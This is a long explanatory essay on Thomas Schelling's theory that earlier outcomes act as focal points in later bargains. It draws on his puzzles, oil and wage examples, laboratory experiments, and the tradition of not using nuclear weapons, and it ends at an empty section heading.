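# Precedent as a focal point: Thomas Schelling on how past outcomes shape later bargains

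## Schelling's argument that past outcomes settle later bargains

A focal precedent is an earlier outcome that the parties to a later bargain settle on because both can see it and each expects the other to settle there. It may have no legal force and little to do with the matter in dispute. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) set out the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and returned to it in *Arms and Influence* (1966). According to the Nobel Prize's page *Thomas C. Schelling*, he worked for the Marshall Plan and the White House between 1948 and 1953, and shared the 2005 economics prize for using game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, to explain conflict and cooperation.

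A *focal point* is an outcome that stands out to all parties, so that each expects the others to choose it. Schelling's first illustration is a couple who lose each other in a department store and have no plan for meeting. Each has to go where the other will look, and the other is reasoning in the same way. The couple face a *coordination problem*, a situation with several stable outcomes where each party does best by matching what the others expect. If the store has a single lost-and-found desk, they may well meet there.

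Unlike the couple, who want the same thing, bargainers want different things, but they also lose if they fail to agree. In *explicit bargaining*, the parties can talk and make offers. In *tacit bargaining*, they reach an understanding through actions and expectations, without stated offers, as drivers do in a traffic jam. The *bargaining range* is the set of outcomes that every party prefers to no agreement.

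### The informal experiments

Chapter 3 of the book contains a set of puzzles that Schelling tried on an "unscientific sample of respondents" (p. 55). In one of them, two people may split $100, and each writes down a claim without talking to the other. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each gets the amount claimed; if they add up to more, both get nothing. When the claims add up to exactly $100, neither player can gain by changing only their own claim, so the rules do not favour an even split over 70-30. Even so, 36 of the 40 people claimed $50.

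Another puzzle bears more closely on precedent because the players start with an arrangement already in place. One player holds a sheet marked with an "X" and the other holds a blank sheet. The holder of the "X" may erase it, and the partner may write one. They win only if exactly one sheet has an "X" at the end, in which case the player with that sheet gets $3 and the other gets $2. They can do this by both leaving their sheets alone or by both changing them. Schelling found that 18 of 22 holders left the "X" where it was and that 14 of 19 partners left their sheets blank, although the partners would have earned more had the "X" moved. He explains on page 64 that the status quo is more obvious than change. If these players were paired at random, about 65% of the pairs would win, which is modestly better than the 50% expected if they tossed coins.

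Even an earlier remark can coordinate the players' choices. In a third game, both players win if they name the same letter out of five, but each letter pays them different amounts and neither knows the other's list. One player proposes R, and then the referee forbids any more talk. Eight of the nine people who had heard this proposal wrote R, which on their list paid $2 when another letter would have paid $5. Five of the eight who had made the proposal also wrote R. Nobody had agreed to R, but it was the only letter anyone had mentioned.

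These samples are tiny, as Schelling acknowledges. He also suspects that so many of his respondents chose to meet a stranger in New York at Grand Central Station because he had found them in New Haven. None of the puzzles gives the players an earlier settlement to copy, though the marked sheet and the letter R come close. The puzzles do show that people who cannot talk often settle on the same outcome, and that some of them accept the smaller prize to do it. Later experimenters have repeated such games under controlled conditions with money at stake.

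### What Schelling says about precedent

On pages 67 to 70, Schelling writes that when the parties to a bargain can talk, precedent has an influence that "greatly exceeds its logical importance or legal force". After one union settles a strike, or one country settles its debts with another, later negotiators often copy the terms with little dispute. He says that long arguments over how to share a cost often end in equal shares, in shares proportional to a common figure such as national product, or in the shares the parties agreed on in an earlier, logically unrelated negotiation. He gives no example of copied shares. His footnote to the sentence on cost sharing concerns contributions to the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which governments set at 1% of national product. This example illustrates the influence of a simple number more than that of precedent.

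Schelling allows that negotiators sometimes have good reason to want uniformity, and that similar circumstances sometimes produce similar results without anyone copying. But more often, he thinks, the parties have "no heart left in the bargaining" once there is a conspicuous precedent. He goes further on page 68, where he argues that a focal point may itself give one side bargaining power, so that a cynic could predict the result without studying the merits of the case or the pressures on either party.

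Schelling's example is how quickly oil agreements in the Middle East converged on a 50-50 formula after the Second World War. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *International Petroleum Agreements-1*, Venezuela introduced equal profit-sharing in 1948, and Saudi Arabia followed at the end of 1950 in an agreement with Aramco, the American-owned company that produced its oil. Schelling speaks of royalties, but the Saudi formula was a 50% income tax, against which Aramco credited the royalty it already paid. *Time* magazine put the Saudi share for 1950 at $90 million, against $60 million under the old terms, and described the dismay of the British, who had been bargaining with Iran for months. Soon Iraq's premier warned that his government might nationalise the Iraq Petroleum Company. The company offered 50-50 within a day, and a British diplomat complained to *Time* that the formula "has become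 a sacred cow".

That diplomat sounds very much like one of Schelling's negotiators who has lost heart, but the case is weaker evidence than it looks. Oil & Gas Journal attributes the spread of the formula to the similar situation of the other producing countries, and a threat of nationalisation is a strong argument with or without a precedent. People also tend to choose equal halves when they have no precedent, as the $100 puzzle shows, so the episode cannot show how much of the formula's appeal came from the Aramco agreement and how much from the simplicity of the fraction. The timing does support the role of precedent, since half was just as simple a fraction in 1945, before the agreement. Iran, however, ignored a last-minute offer on similar lines.

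The formula also did not last. Time's *Saudi Arabia* recounts that eight years after the Aramco agreement, companies often honoured the formula on paper but broke it through side bonuses, generous rents and gifts of Cadillacs and aeroplanes. Other buyers broke it openly. A Japanese group agreed to pay 56% for one concession in the Persian Gulf, and when Standard Oil of Indiana agreed to pay Iran 75% for another, Time pronounced the even split dead. Competition for concessions had changed what each side could get elsewhere, and so changed the bargaining range.

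### The argument by premises

Schelling gives his explanation mainly on page 70. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. In most bargains, many different outcomes are better for both sides than no agreement.
2. Within that range, each side holds firm only where it expects the other to yield.
3. The sides can therefore agree only if their expectations meet at one point.
4. Expectations tend to meet at points that differ in kind from their surroundings, and not at points that differ only by degree.
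5. A conspicuous earlier outcome is a point of this sort.

If all five hold, the parties will tend to settle on the precedent, and they may do so without thinking it fair, relevant or binding.

A precedent can only select among outcomes within the bargaining range, meaning those that both sides would accept anyway. Suppose that A and B are to divide $100 and that an earlier pair divided the same sum 60-40. If A can walk away and collect $70 elsewhere, the earlier split lies outside the range and A will ignore it. If B can also collect $40 elsewhere, the two need $110 between them, so no range exists and no focal point will produce a deal.

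Within the range, something other than logic has to settle the bargain. Each side would rather concede than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other. "I must concede because he won't" is a sound reason to concede, but the other side can reason the same way, and Schelling remarks on page 22 that the parties then have no resting place.

Schelling's argument depends heavily on the claim that bargainers' expectations meet at points that differ in kind from those around them. He defends it with an observation about concessions. A negotiator who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and make a stand there, but one who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep retreating, because nothing distinguishes 49% from 48%. The party who stops at a conspicuous point can at least ask "If not here, where?", and the other side often has no good reply. This is plausible psychology, and it fits bargainers'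 tendency to split the difference and settle on round numbers. But the claim is empirical, and bargainers who care about each percentage point and have time to argue may well end up at 47%.

An earlier outcome can act as a focal point only if both sides know of it and each knows that the other does, so a secret settlement cannot be one. It should also be the only candidate of its kind. In one of Schelling's map puzzles, the players had to find each other in a landscape with one house and many crossroads. The eleven who went to the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads went to four different ones. Bargainers with five well-known precedents that support five different outcomes face the same problem as the players who chose crossroads.

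### A worked example

A smaller version of the $100 puzzle shows what a precedent changes. Two players, A and B, make their claims at the same time. A may claim $60 or $50, and B may claim $40 or $50. If the claims total at most $100, each player gets the amount they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing.

| | B claims $40 | B claims $50 |
|---|---|---|
| **A claims $60** | A gets $60, B gets $40 | Both get nothing |
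| **A claims $50** | A gets $50, B gets $40 | Each gets $50 |

The game has two stable outcomes in which each player makes a definite choice, a 60-40 split and a 50-50 split. In either, a player who alone changes their claim does worse.

Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B claiming $40. Claiming $60 then earns A 60*p* dollars on average, while claiming $50 earns $50 whatever B does. A should claim $60 only if 60*p* is greater than 50, so *p* must exceed 5/6. Now let *q* be the probability B assigns to A claiming $60. Claiming $40 guarantees B $40, while claiming $50 earns 50(1 − *q*) dollars on average. B should claim $40 if 40 is greater than 50(1 − *q*), so *q* must exceed 1/5.

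With no precedent, people naturally expect an even split. Nine in ten of Schelling's respondents claimed half. If A takes that as a guide and puts *p* at 1/10, A expects $6 from claiming $60 and will not consider it. B, who puts *q* at 1/10 or less, expects at least $45 from claiming $50, so both claim $50.

Now suppose that last month two people in the same positions divided the money 60-40, and that A and B both know this and know that the other knows. B now thinks there is a 3/10 chance that A will claim $60. That makes a claim of $50 worth only $35 to B, so B claims $40. A can follow this reasoning, and if it makes A 90% sure that B will claim $40, a claim of $60 is worth $54 to A, so A makes it. The numbers in the table haven't changed, so the precedent affected the claims only by changing what each player believes about the other.

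The thresholds are far apart, so a precedent strong enough to move B may be too weak to move A. B gives way on a fairly slight suspicion, because claiming $40 gives up only $10 if A claims $50, while claiming $50 loses a safe $40 if A claims $60. A risks a safe $50 for the chance of $10 more, and so needs to be nearly certain that B will give way. A faint or half-forgotten precedent might worry B without emboldening A, in which case B claims $40, A claims $50 and they leave $10 on the table. A precedent known only to A doesn't help either, because B would still claim $50.

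Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, also separates payoffs from expectations, using the example of two imaginary islands. On both, people meet in pairs every day and choose to be friendly or aggressive. Two friendly people get 50 each, two aggressive people get 20 each, and a friendly person who meets an aggressive one gets 0 while the other gets 40. Both patterns are stable, so a precedent can keep people at an outcome they would all like to leave. If past experience has led the people of one island to expect aggression, they stay poor, because a lone reformer who tries friendliness drops from 20 to 0.

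The game theorist John Harsanyi held that a rational bargainer does not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he would concede himself in the same position. This implies an equal split whenever the positions are equal, regardless of what another pair did before. Schelling replies on pages 281 and 282 with an invented case in which two players divide $100 into $80 and $20. They explain that they had read in a bulletin that another pair did so, and were confident that both would take this as the indication of what to expect. The player who took $20 correctly foresaw that the other would insist on $80, and would have earned nothing by holding out. Unless rationality is defined as a preference for symmetry, neither player made an error. This is a good answer to Harsanyi, but it shows only that following a precedent can be rational, not how often real people behave this way.

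### Does it still work when the parties can talk?

In chapter 3, Schelling extends his argument to bargains in which people can talk, as they do in most important ones, although the puzzles and the worked example forbid conversation. People who can make offers would seem to have little need of hints, but he argues, partly by analogy, that if people can coordinate their expectations in silence, the same ability probably operates when they talk. The frequency of suspiciously tidy outcomes in real negotiations suggests that it does. Even when people can talk, anyone can announce a final concession, and the other side still has to decide whether to believe it.

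Appendix B, on pages 267 to 272, contains a tighter argument. Two players may talk freely about how to divide $100 until a bell rings at midnight. Each keeps a current offer on record. At the bell a referee compares the two offers, and the players get their money only if the offers are compatible. Recording or changing an offer takes some time, say a minute, so at 11:59 each player must make a final choice without seeing the other's final offer or being able to respond to it. The game therefore ends as a tacit one, however much the players have talked.

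Either player can bring about the tacit game by refusing to agree until 11:59. If both can foresee its outcome, and that outcome wastes none of the money, neither has a reason to accept less beforehand. If a precedent leads both to expect a 60-40 split in A's favor at the last moment, A will turn down $55 at nine o'clock, and B has no good way to change A's mind. On these assumptions, the game with talking has the same solution as the tacit game.

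Schelling himself challenges these demanding assumptions over the next few pages. The players may be unable to predict the outcome of the tacit game with confidence. The rules may also prevent the tacit game from producing an agreement. If the parties are dividing a hundred objects and may keep whatever portion they have agreed on by midnight, neither loses anything by claiming all of them at the last moment, and both end up with nothing.

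Talk can also create a new focal point. Suppose two players must divide a hundred objects of equal value, object by object, and get nothing unless their lists match. One player has named the eighty he wants, and the other has refused. A minute before the deadline, that rejected list is the only complete division both have seen, and they have almost no chance of both choosing any other. A recent proposal may therefore influence the outcome more than an older precedent does, even if the proposal is outrageous and the precedent is respectable.

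The argument also depends on both players having the same moves open to them. On page 276 Schelling adds a turnstile through which a player can leave the room but not come back, with the current offer still on record. A player who offers 80-20 and gets out first wins, because the other can only accept or take nothing. This is a *commitment*, a step that makes it impossible for a party to concede later or leaves it worse off if it does, and it can override a precedent. Schelling concludes that the perfectly symmetrical game is a special case. Real negotiations also differ from that game because few of them end at a time everyone knows in advance, and parties who dislike the likely outcome can often adjourn.

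The last-moment argument shows that permission to talk does not by itself remove the need for a focal point, but it does not show that the precedent will be the focal point. Schelling claims no more than this on pages 73 and 74. He says the need to coordinate expectations may be the main principle of tacit bargaining, but calls it one of the important principles of explicit bargaining. He also concedes that focal points "may certainly be different when speech is allowed", and I would put most weight on that concession.

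### Choosing the precedent

Schelling thinks that when a conspicuous precedent largely decides the outcome, bargaining skill is used earlier, when the parties settle what the bargain is about and which comparisons come to mind (p. 69). His example is a committee dividing a cost among its members. Its decision is affected by whether the terms of reference use the word "dues" or "taxes", whether the staff have prepared figures for national income or for the balance of payments, and whether some members sat on an earlier committee and remember what it decided. The example resembles work he had done himself. He writes in *Autobiography* (2006) that he spent two and a half years with the Marshall Plan in Copenhagen and Paris, then joined the White House staff that went on to manage all American foreign aid programmes.

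One of the puzzles in chapter 3 shows how a small detail can lead people to a particular division. Two people with incomes of $100 and $150 must pay $25 in tax between them, and each writes down a share without consulting the other. If the shares fall short of $25, each has to pay the full $25. The incomes have no bearing on these rules, and an equal split would work, but 12 of the 16 respondents wrote shares proportional to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling gave other people the same question with details of family size and spending habits added, most of them chose equal shares.

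Given that result, Schelling recommends that a party who faces an unwelcome precedent confuse the issue by finding several definitions for every term and adding enough other information to drown out the signal. Attacking the precedent directly may work less well. Schelling points out on page 79 that a party who rejects a proposal also proves that he has heard it, and unless he names a rival, the rejected proposal is still the only one both sides have in mind.

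## Precedent told apart from reputation, convention and anchoring

Suppose a union wins a 5% raise at one plant, then wins 5% at a second. The first settlement may have served as a focal precedent, but the match could have other causes. The union may have staked its reputation on getting 5%. Employers in that industry may customarily copy each other's settlements. The 5% figure may have influenced the managers' estimate of what they could afford. Or the two plants may have had similar profits and similar trouble hiring, in which case the first settlement had no effect on the second.

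If 5% is a focal precedent, both sides at the second plant know about the first settlement and each expects the other to stop there. The earlier raise could have gone to a different union at a different firm, provided the case was famous enough. The figure favours neither side, since managers can use it to resist a demand for 7% and the union can use it to refuse 3%.

### Reputation and commitment

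In chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a union that also negotiates with other plants (pp. 29–30). If the union makes any retreat dramatically visible, a concession at this plant will weaken its position at the next one, and the managers can see that it has to hold firm. An employer with one plant and one union has no reputation in other negotiations to put at risk.

Unlike a focal precedent, a commitment changes the bargaining range. Suppose the union would accept as little as 2% to avoid a strike, and the managers would pay as much as 6%. A focal precedent picks out 5% within that range and leaves the range unchanged. If a commitment means that settling below 5% would hurt the union more than a strike, the range shrinks to between 5% and 6%. If the managers can in fact pay no more than 4%, the commitment causes a strike, whereas the precedent would just be no help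 in reaching a deal.

A party can also stake a precedent. On page 34 Schelling points out that nobody would believe a firm commitment to a wage of $2.0714, because $2.0244 would do just as well. A commitment to cost-of-living increases that come out at $2.0714 is easier to believe. He adds that a party can put the principle itself at risk, as when a government that has always refused to recognise regimes imposed by force bases a new demand on that refusal. If the government gives way, it loses the principle as well as the case. The union could do the same by calling its 5% "parity between plants".

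If the terms at the second plant will stay secret, or the union has no further plants to bargain with, the union has no reputation to protect by holding out for 5%, but the precedent would still work as a focal point. The way a party retreats also helps distinguish the two. A union that has committed itself to 5% needs an excuse to accept less, and Schelling suggests that negotiators can supply one by replacing part of the wage with fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage figure (p. 30). Parties who were using 5% only to coordinate don't need such an excuse.

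Past bargains can also show what sort of opponent one is facing. A union that struck for six weeks to get its 5% has shown that it will strike. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested a model in which some bargainers are obstinate in their demands, which gives the others a reason to imitate them, and their subjects did so. One could separate reputation from focal precedent by looking at a second plant with a different union, because that union does not inherit the first one's reputation but can still point to the 5%.

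### Convention

The American philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a convention is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring coordination problem. Everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform as long as the others do. In one of his examples, from Oberlin, Ohio, the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to expect that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited.

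Precedent can start and sustain such a regularity. People who have coordinated in one way tend to do so again because the earlier success stands out, and each repetition gives them another precedent to follow. Eventually they expect the same of people they have never dealt with.

Lewis also noted that any two situations are alike in countless ways, so a past case could in principle recommend almost anything. Precedents are useful only because people tend to notice the same likenesses. The second plant has the same union as the first, but it may also resemble the plant across the road, where another union took 2%. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli, in *How Large Looms the Ghost of the Past?*, summarises a theory by Michael Bacharach and Michele Bernasconi that makes this more exact. A description helps people coordinate if it comes readily to mind and fits few of the options. Thinking of countries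 where English is the first language would help two strangers trying to name the same European country, since only Britain and Ireland qualify. "Countries one of us has visited" would help two seasoned travellers much less, because it fits many countries.

A single departure seldom ends a convention, because a series of cases supports it, whereas a lone precedent may lose its influence as soon as another well-known plant settles at 3%. Changes in the leading settlement are also informative. If the other plants follow the first one down to 3% the next year, the convention is to follow the leader, and 5% was only the earlier year's result.

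The distinction is not always this sharp. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020) write in their review of the experiments, *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, that it is unclear whether focal points give rise to conventions or conventions give rise to focal points. Lewis also limited his account to situations in which people's interests mostly coincide, so it fits a wage dispute only loosely.

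### Anchoring

Anchoring is a bias in one person's estimate, and it can occur when that person has nobody to coordinate with. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, describes the best-known demonstration. People watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated, on their own, what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 for those who saw 10 and 45 for those who saw 65.

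A manager who has just read about the 5% raise might likewise decide that the firm can afford 4.5%, when 3% had seemed the limit an hour earlier. This could happen even if the manager were certain that the union had never heard of the first plant. One obvious test is therefore to hide the figure from one side. A focal precedent would then stop working, but an anchor would still affect whoever saw the number. The pattern of settlements may also differ. Anchoring usually moves estimates part of the way towards a number, so settlements would be spread out but closer to 5%, whereas a focal precedent should produce a cluster at 5% itself.

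### Experiments that supply the history

Real wage settlements seldom come with such convenient variations. In a laboratory, the experimenter can decide what happened earlier and who knows about it.

The classic study is van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991). Nine people repeatedly chose a number from 1 to 7, usually for ten rounds, without talking. After each round they learned the median choice. In the main version, a player earned 60 cents plus 10 cents times the median, minus 5 cents times the square of the distance between the player's number and the median. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30, and if everyone chose 4, each earned $1.00. But a player who chose 7 when the median was 4 earned only 55 cents. So if all nine chose the same number, no one could earn more by switching alone,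 and everyone earned more when that number was higher.

Crawford (1997) recounts in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-in, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* that every group settled on the median of its own first round, which differed from group to group and was usually too low. So people can get stuck with a bad precedent even when they all have the same interests and can see the better outcome.

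This needn't involve much thought about what others expect. Crawford explains the results with a simple learning rule. A player's next choice is a weighted average of the last median and the player's own last choice, plus a random error that shrinks with experience. His players predict what the others will do without having to reason about what the others predict of them.

Other versions of the game show that the first result does not always determine later ones. When payoffs depended on the lowest choice in a group of 14 to 16 people, instead of the median, choices fell towards 1 wherever the group had started. In another version, 18 people bid in each round for nine places in the median game. All eight groups bid the price up to a level that players could recover only if everyone chose 7, and within five rounds they were all choosing 7. By paying that much for a place, players showed the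 others that they meant to choose 7.

Two plants with similar profits also raise a problem of cause and effect. A group of cautious people will probably start low and would stay low even without a precedent. Al-Ubaydli dealt with this by assigning the precedent at random. His players chose between a safe $3 and a risky option that paid $5 if most of the group chose it and $1 if not. They played two rounds in groups of seven, then a third in groups of three. In some groups of seven, four of the players were computers that all made the same choice, so chance decided what the majority did. The three people then played the last round without the computers.

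| Where the precedent came from | Good precedents that lasted | Bad precedents that lasted |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own choices | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Computers, at random | 9 of 9 | 3 of 10 |

In the all-human groups the precedent seems to decide everything, but when precedents were random, a good one raised the chance of a good outcome by only 30 percentage points, and even that is uncertain with so few groups (p = 0.08). Part of the gap probably comes from attitudes to risk, since the people who chose the safe option at the start were more cautious in a separate test. The comparison is imperfect because everyone knew that computers had set the random precedents and may have discounted them. Still, seven of the ten groups with a bad precedent abandoned it at the first chance, although on Schelling's account an earlier outcome can guide people even when it has little relevance.

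In these games everyone wants the same outcome. The experiment in Roth and Schoumaker's *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (1982) is closer to the union's situation. Thirty students bargained in pairs over 100 lottery tickets, each giving a 1% chance of a prize. The prize was $40 for one player and $10 for the other. A 50-50 split gives both the same chance of winning, while giving 20 tickets to the $40 player and 80 to the $10 player gives both the same expected winnings of $8. Each player stated a demand and then, if the demands clashed, either repeated it or accepted the other's offer. If both repeated their demands, they got nothing.

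The students played 25 games. Two of the three groups played the first 15 against a computer program but believed they were playing each other. One program led its group to expect 20-80, and the other 50-50. The third group played among themselves throughout. In the last ten games everyone bargained with real people, and each player could see how the opponent had done in games 11 to 15.

In games that ended in agreement, the players with the $40 prize averaged 27.3% of the tickets in the 20-80 group, 49.7% in the 50-50 group and 43.2% in the third group. These differences did not fade over the ten games. In the 20-80 group, 36 of the 41 agreements gave the $40 player 35 tickets or fewer. One $40 player in that group seems to have held out more than the rest, getting an even split twice and nothing three times. Counting failures as zero, this player averaged 22.6 tickets a game, against 22.4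 for the group as a whole.

These results are a problem for John Harsanyi's view that rational players could work out from the game itself who would give way. Suppose the $40 player demands 50 tickets and the $10 player demands 80. The $40 player can get 20 for certain by accepting the other's demand, so repeating their own is worthwhile only if the chance that the opponent also repeats is below 60%. The $10 player can get 50 for certain, so their limit is 37.5%. In Harsanyi's theory, the player with the lower limit, here the $10 player, concedes, and both players foresee this. But a $40 player who has met 15 opponents in a row that never conceded will put the chance of another refusal far above 60%, and will concede first.

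Roth and Schoumaker also rule out reputation as an explanation. The players did not know that anyone would see their record until after they had made it, and they could not change it later, so they had no reason to stand firm to build a reputation. The design does less to exclude anchoring or habit, because each player had also experienced the same split firsthand 15 times. A useful test would have players only read about other people's bargains, as the union would if another union had won the 5%.

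### Training that did not last

Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, asked how long an implanted focal point survives. Their 252 students, in groups of 12, made claims on lottery tickets towards a $10 prize. Player I could get at most about 10 tickets in a game and player II about 5, and the students alternated between the two roles. In ten practice games, robot opponents drifted towards one of four divisions, each of which some theorist had recommended as a solution:

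- 4.1 tickets each, which gives both players the same gain
- 6.8 and 3.4, which gives both the same share of their maximum
- 8.4 and 2.9, which makes the product of the two gains as large as possible
- 9.9 and 2.1, which makes the total as large as possible

Forty games against real people followed.

The training worked at first. The second and third divisions then held up fairly well, but the first and last did not. In the five main groups trained on equal gains, player I's median claim rose from between 4.6 and 5.0 at the start of the real games to between 6.35 and 7.2 at the end.

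The precedent wore down because claims that slightly exceeded the available total still had some chance of success, so at many divisions one player could do a little better by changing their claim slightly. Near the equal split, player I could gain about 0.7 of a ticket, worth about seven cents, by asking for more, and that was enough to cause the drift. The students' screens displayed the expected return on each claim, which must have encouraged them to look for such gains, but five groups without that display drifted in much the same way.

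This limits focal precedents more tightly than the bargaining range does. All four divisions were better for both players than no agreement, and the students had learned to expect them, but they lasted only where neither player could gain much by moving away from them. If the union at the second plant can keep asking for another tenth of a per cent at little risk, 5% may not last long.

Afterwards, the students said what they thought a fair division would be. Across groups, the median answer rose almost exactly one for one with the median claim at the end of play, although individual answers varied widely. People may come to see the settlement they are used to as the fair one. A precedent could then last after the expectations that produced it have gone, and it would be hard to distinguish from a fairness norm.

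### Opposed interests and competing cues

Much of the evidence on the limits of focal points concerns labels and positions, not precedents. Isoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich (2008) in which two people had to choose the same option, X or Y. When both options paid each player $5, 76% chose X, so two random players would have matched 64% of the time. When X instead paid one player $5.10 and the other $5, and Y did the reverse, the matching rate fell to 38%, below the 50% expected from tossing coins.

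The result is less drastic when people bargain over objects. In a 2013 experiment covered by the same review, two players saw two discs on a board and each claimed one or both. If they claimed the same disc, neither earned anything. Each disc lay nearer to a different player, which suggested the obvious division of each taking the nearer one. The table gives the share of the available money that pairs could expect to earn with and without this cue.

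| Value of the two discs | With a nearer disc for each player | Without |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | 84.4% | 46.7% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% |
| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% |

The cue helps a great deal when the players don't mind who gets which disc and hardly at all when one disc is worth ten times as much as the other. A later experiment separated unequal payoffs from conflict of interest by giving the same player the larger payoff whichever outcome the pair chose. Those pairs agreed more often than pairs whose interests clashed, so the main obstacle is conflict of interest rather than unequal payoffs.

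Precedents may be less fragile than labels. Ignoring the label X breaks no rule, but a player who ignores a known settlement may seem to be asking for special treatment. Roth and Schoumaker's players also had sharply opposed interests, and their history still moved the outcome by more than 20 tickets in 100.

The results of a 2014 experiment are harder to reconcile with Schelling's account. Players had 90 seconds to bargain openly over the discs, with both sides' claims on screen. They first made sure to leave little unclaimed, then tried to keep the shares even. The positions of the discs mattered only when several divisions met both aims equally well, and then they influenced who got the larger share. If precedents work the same way, the 5% raise will matter most when the two sides at the second plant have no simpler or fairer figure to agree on.

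Bargainers often have several focal points to choose from. In a 1992 experiment, two players pooled four aces to earn £10 and then each named a share. Among players who had contributed three of the aces, 52% asked for half the money, only 12% asked for the £7.50 that matched their share of the aces, and 24% compromised at £6. Such compromises can fail. Crawford (2013) reports in *Behavioural Economics* that between 8% and 33% of bargains broke down in earlier experiments by Alvin Roth and others, which used lottery tickets and unequal prizes. Breakdowns were most common when the players knew enough to apply more than one rule of fair division, or when it was not public who knew what. If a union cites the 5% at its last plant and managers cite the 2% across the road, the union may end up on strike even though both sides would have accepted either figure.

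## The non-use of nuclear weapons as a precedent

Enemies at war have fewer chances than a union and its managers to choose between competing focal points, and failure does them more harm. They seldom negotiate at length over the rules of the fighting, and neither trusts the other to keep to detailed terms. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) argues that they can still settle on limits by tacit bargaining, as long as each side can recognise the limits from the other's behaviour.

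### Why "none" is easier than "some"

Schelling's main examples are poison gas in the Second World War and nuclear weapons in the Korean War of 1950–53. Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other in battle, although Japan used it against China, which could not retaliate in kind. The European belligerents had all signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical weapons in war. Schelling thinks the treaty by itself explains little of this restraint, since only the threat of retaliation in kind could enforce it (p. 131).

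Schelling puts more weight on the simplicity of "no gas". The two sides could have allowed gas only against soldiers, only in artillery shells or only in defence. Some of these rules might have been sensible, and some might have favoured neither side, but there were many of them, and without talks each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind. "No nuclears" was simple in the same way. If a country may drop ten bombs, he asks, why not eleven? If it may destroy a bridge over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, it will soon find a second target that is almost as tempting (p. 132).

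By the late 1950s some nuclear weapons were small enough for ground troops to use locally, and their advocates argued that they were just another form of artillery. In Appendix A of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling replies that a partial limit is harder to find when nuclear weapons come in every size and suit every kind of target (p. 261). The only limit that then stands out is not using them at all. He suggests a test in which people who cannot confer each write down a limit on nuclear weapons and win a prize only if they all write the same one. He predicts that anyone who writes a complicated limit will match few others, if any (pp. 262–263).

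Schelling reports no results from this game, and it would leave a gap in the argument anyway, because the players could choose "no limits at all", which is as simple as "no nuclear weapons". Simplicity can explain why two enemies would not stop at eleven bombs, but they need another reason to stop at zero rather than set no limit.

### How the line gained authority

Both sides in a war stop short of using nuclear weapons partly because they want to avoid a much worse war and partly because they have stopped there before. Schelling calls such a line a *threshold*. Both sides see it as a difference in kind, so crossing it signals a new policy.

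A threshold can gain this status by accident. During the Korean War, American forces relied on the port of Pusan. North Korea did not bomb it early on, perhaps because its aircraft were busy supporting the ground war. Over time, the Americans came to depend on the port's safety and unloaded ships at night with the lights on. Schelling thinks that modest raids at the start might have seemed part of the general fighting, whereas a later attack would have been an abrupt change (p. 156).

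Schelling makes the same argument about nuclear weapons in the Korean War, which he considers the more important case. Had the United States used them as a matter of course, other countries would have expected it to do so again. A government that wanted to be free to use them later, in Vietnam or over Berlin, would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need (pp. 156–157). Doing something unprecedented takes more argument and more willingness to upset expectations than repeating it does. After the first breach, the enemy already expects another, so there is less to gain by holding back (p. 132).

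The Americans do not seem to have set this precedent on purpose. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalls that the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington to urge President Truman not to use nuclear weapons. But Schelling does not remember the American government or public worrying much about the consequences of showing that the weapons were usable. As at Pusan, later observers could take the restraint as a guide whatever had caused it. Korea is therefore evidence of how a tradition might begin, but not much evidence of whether the tradition restrained Truman, since it barely existed then.

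### What a first use would change

Appendix A closes with four conclusions (pp. 263–266). The first is that the distinction between nuclear and other weapons is real, because both sides recognise it, and that governments can strengthen or weaken it. Even talks about a test ban would strengthen it. A government that found the distinction a nuisance could weaken it by using "nuclear dynamite" to move earth in poor countries, or by setting off real nuclear weapons to train friendly troops to survive them.

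Schelling warns that a single use of nuclear weapons may destroy the main inhibition against using them. A country cannot use them in a war where they suit it and then count on the old rule in the next one. In 1960 he wrote that such a use would substantially discredit this limit "for all time" (p. 265).

By 2005 Schelling was less certain. He asks whether President Nixon would have cared in 1970 about nineteen years without nuclear use if Truman had used the weapons against the Chinese in Korea. He also asks whether the Soviet Union would have held back in Afghanistan if Nixon had then used them in Vietnam. His answer is "we do not know" (p. 372). New horror might have restored the inhibition with even greater force, or the weapons might have proved effective and even seemed to save lives, especially against an enemy without nuclear weapons. Much might have depended on whether the user kept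 to military targets.

Schelling's remaining conclusions concern how to conduct a war once nuclear weapons have been used. His example is Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held against the communist mainland. If the United States defended it with nuclear weapons, he argues, Washington should worry less about the island than about the pattern it was setting for later wars. He compares this to a teacher arguing with a pupil who pulls a switchblade. The teacher now has to deal mainly with the knife, whatever the argument was about.

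In replying, the enemy would also be bargaining over the rules for future wars. China or the Soviet Union might answer with nuclear weapons even if these did nothing to capture Quemoy, because failing to answer would leave it in a submissive position in the next war. A planner who asked only whether a nuclear reply made sense on the battlefield could badly underestimate the chance of one. These predictions about a second user remain untested, since only the United States had atomic bombs when it used them in 1945.

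### Dulles, Johnson and the smaller bomb

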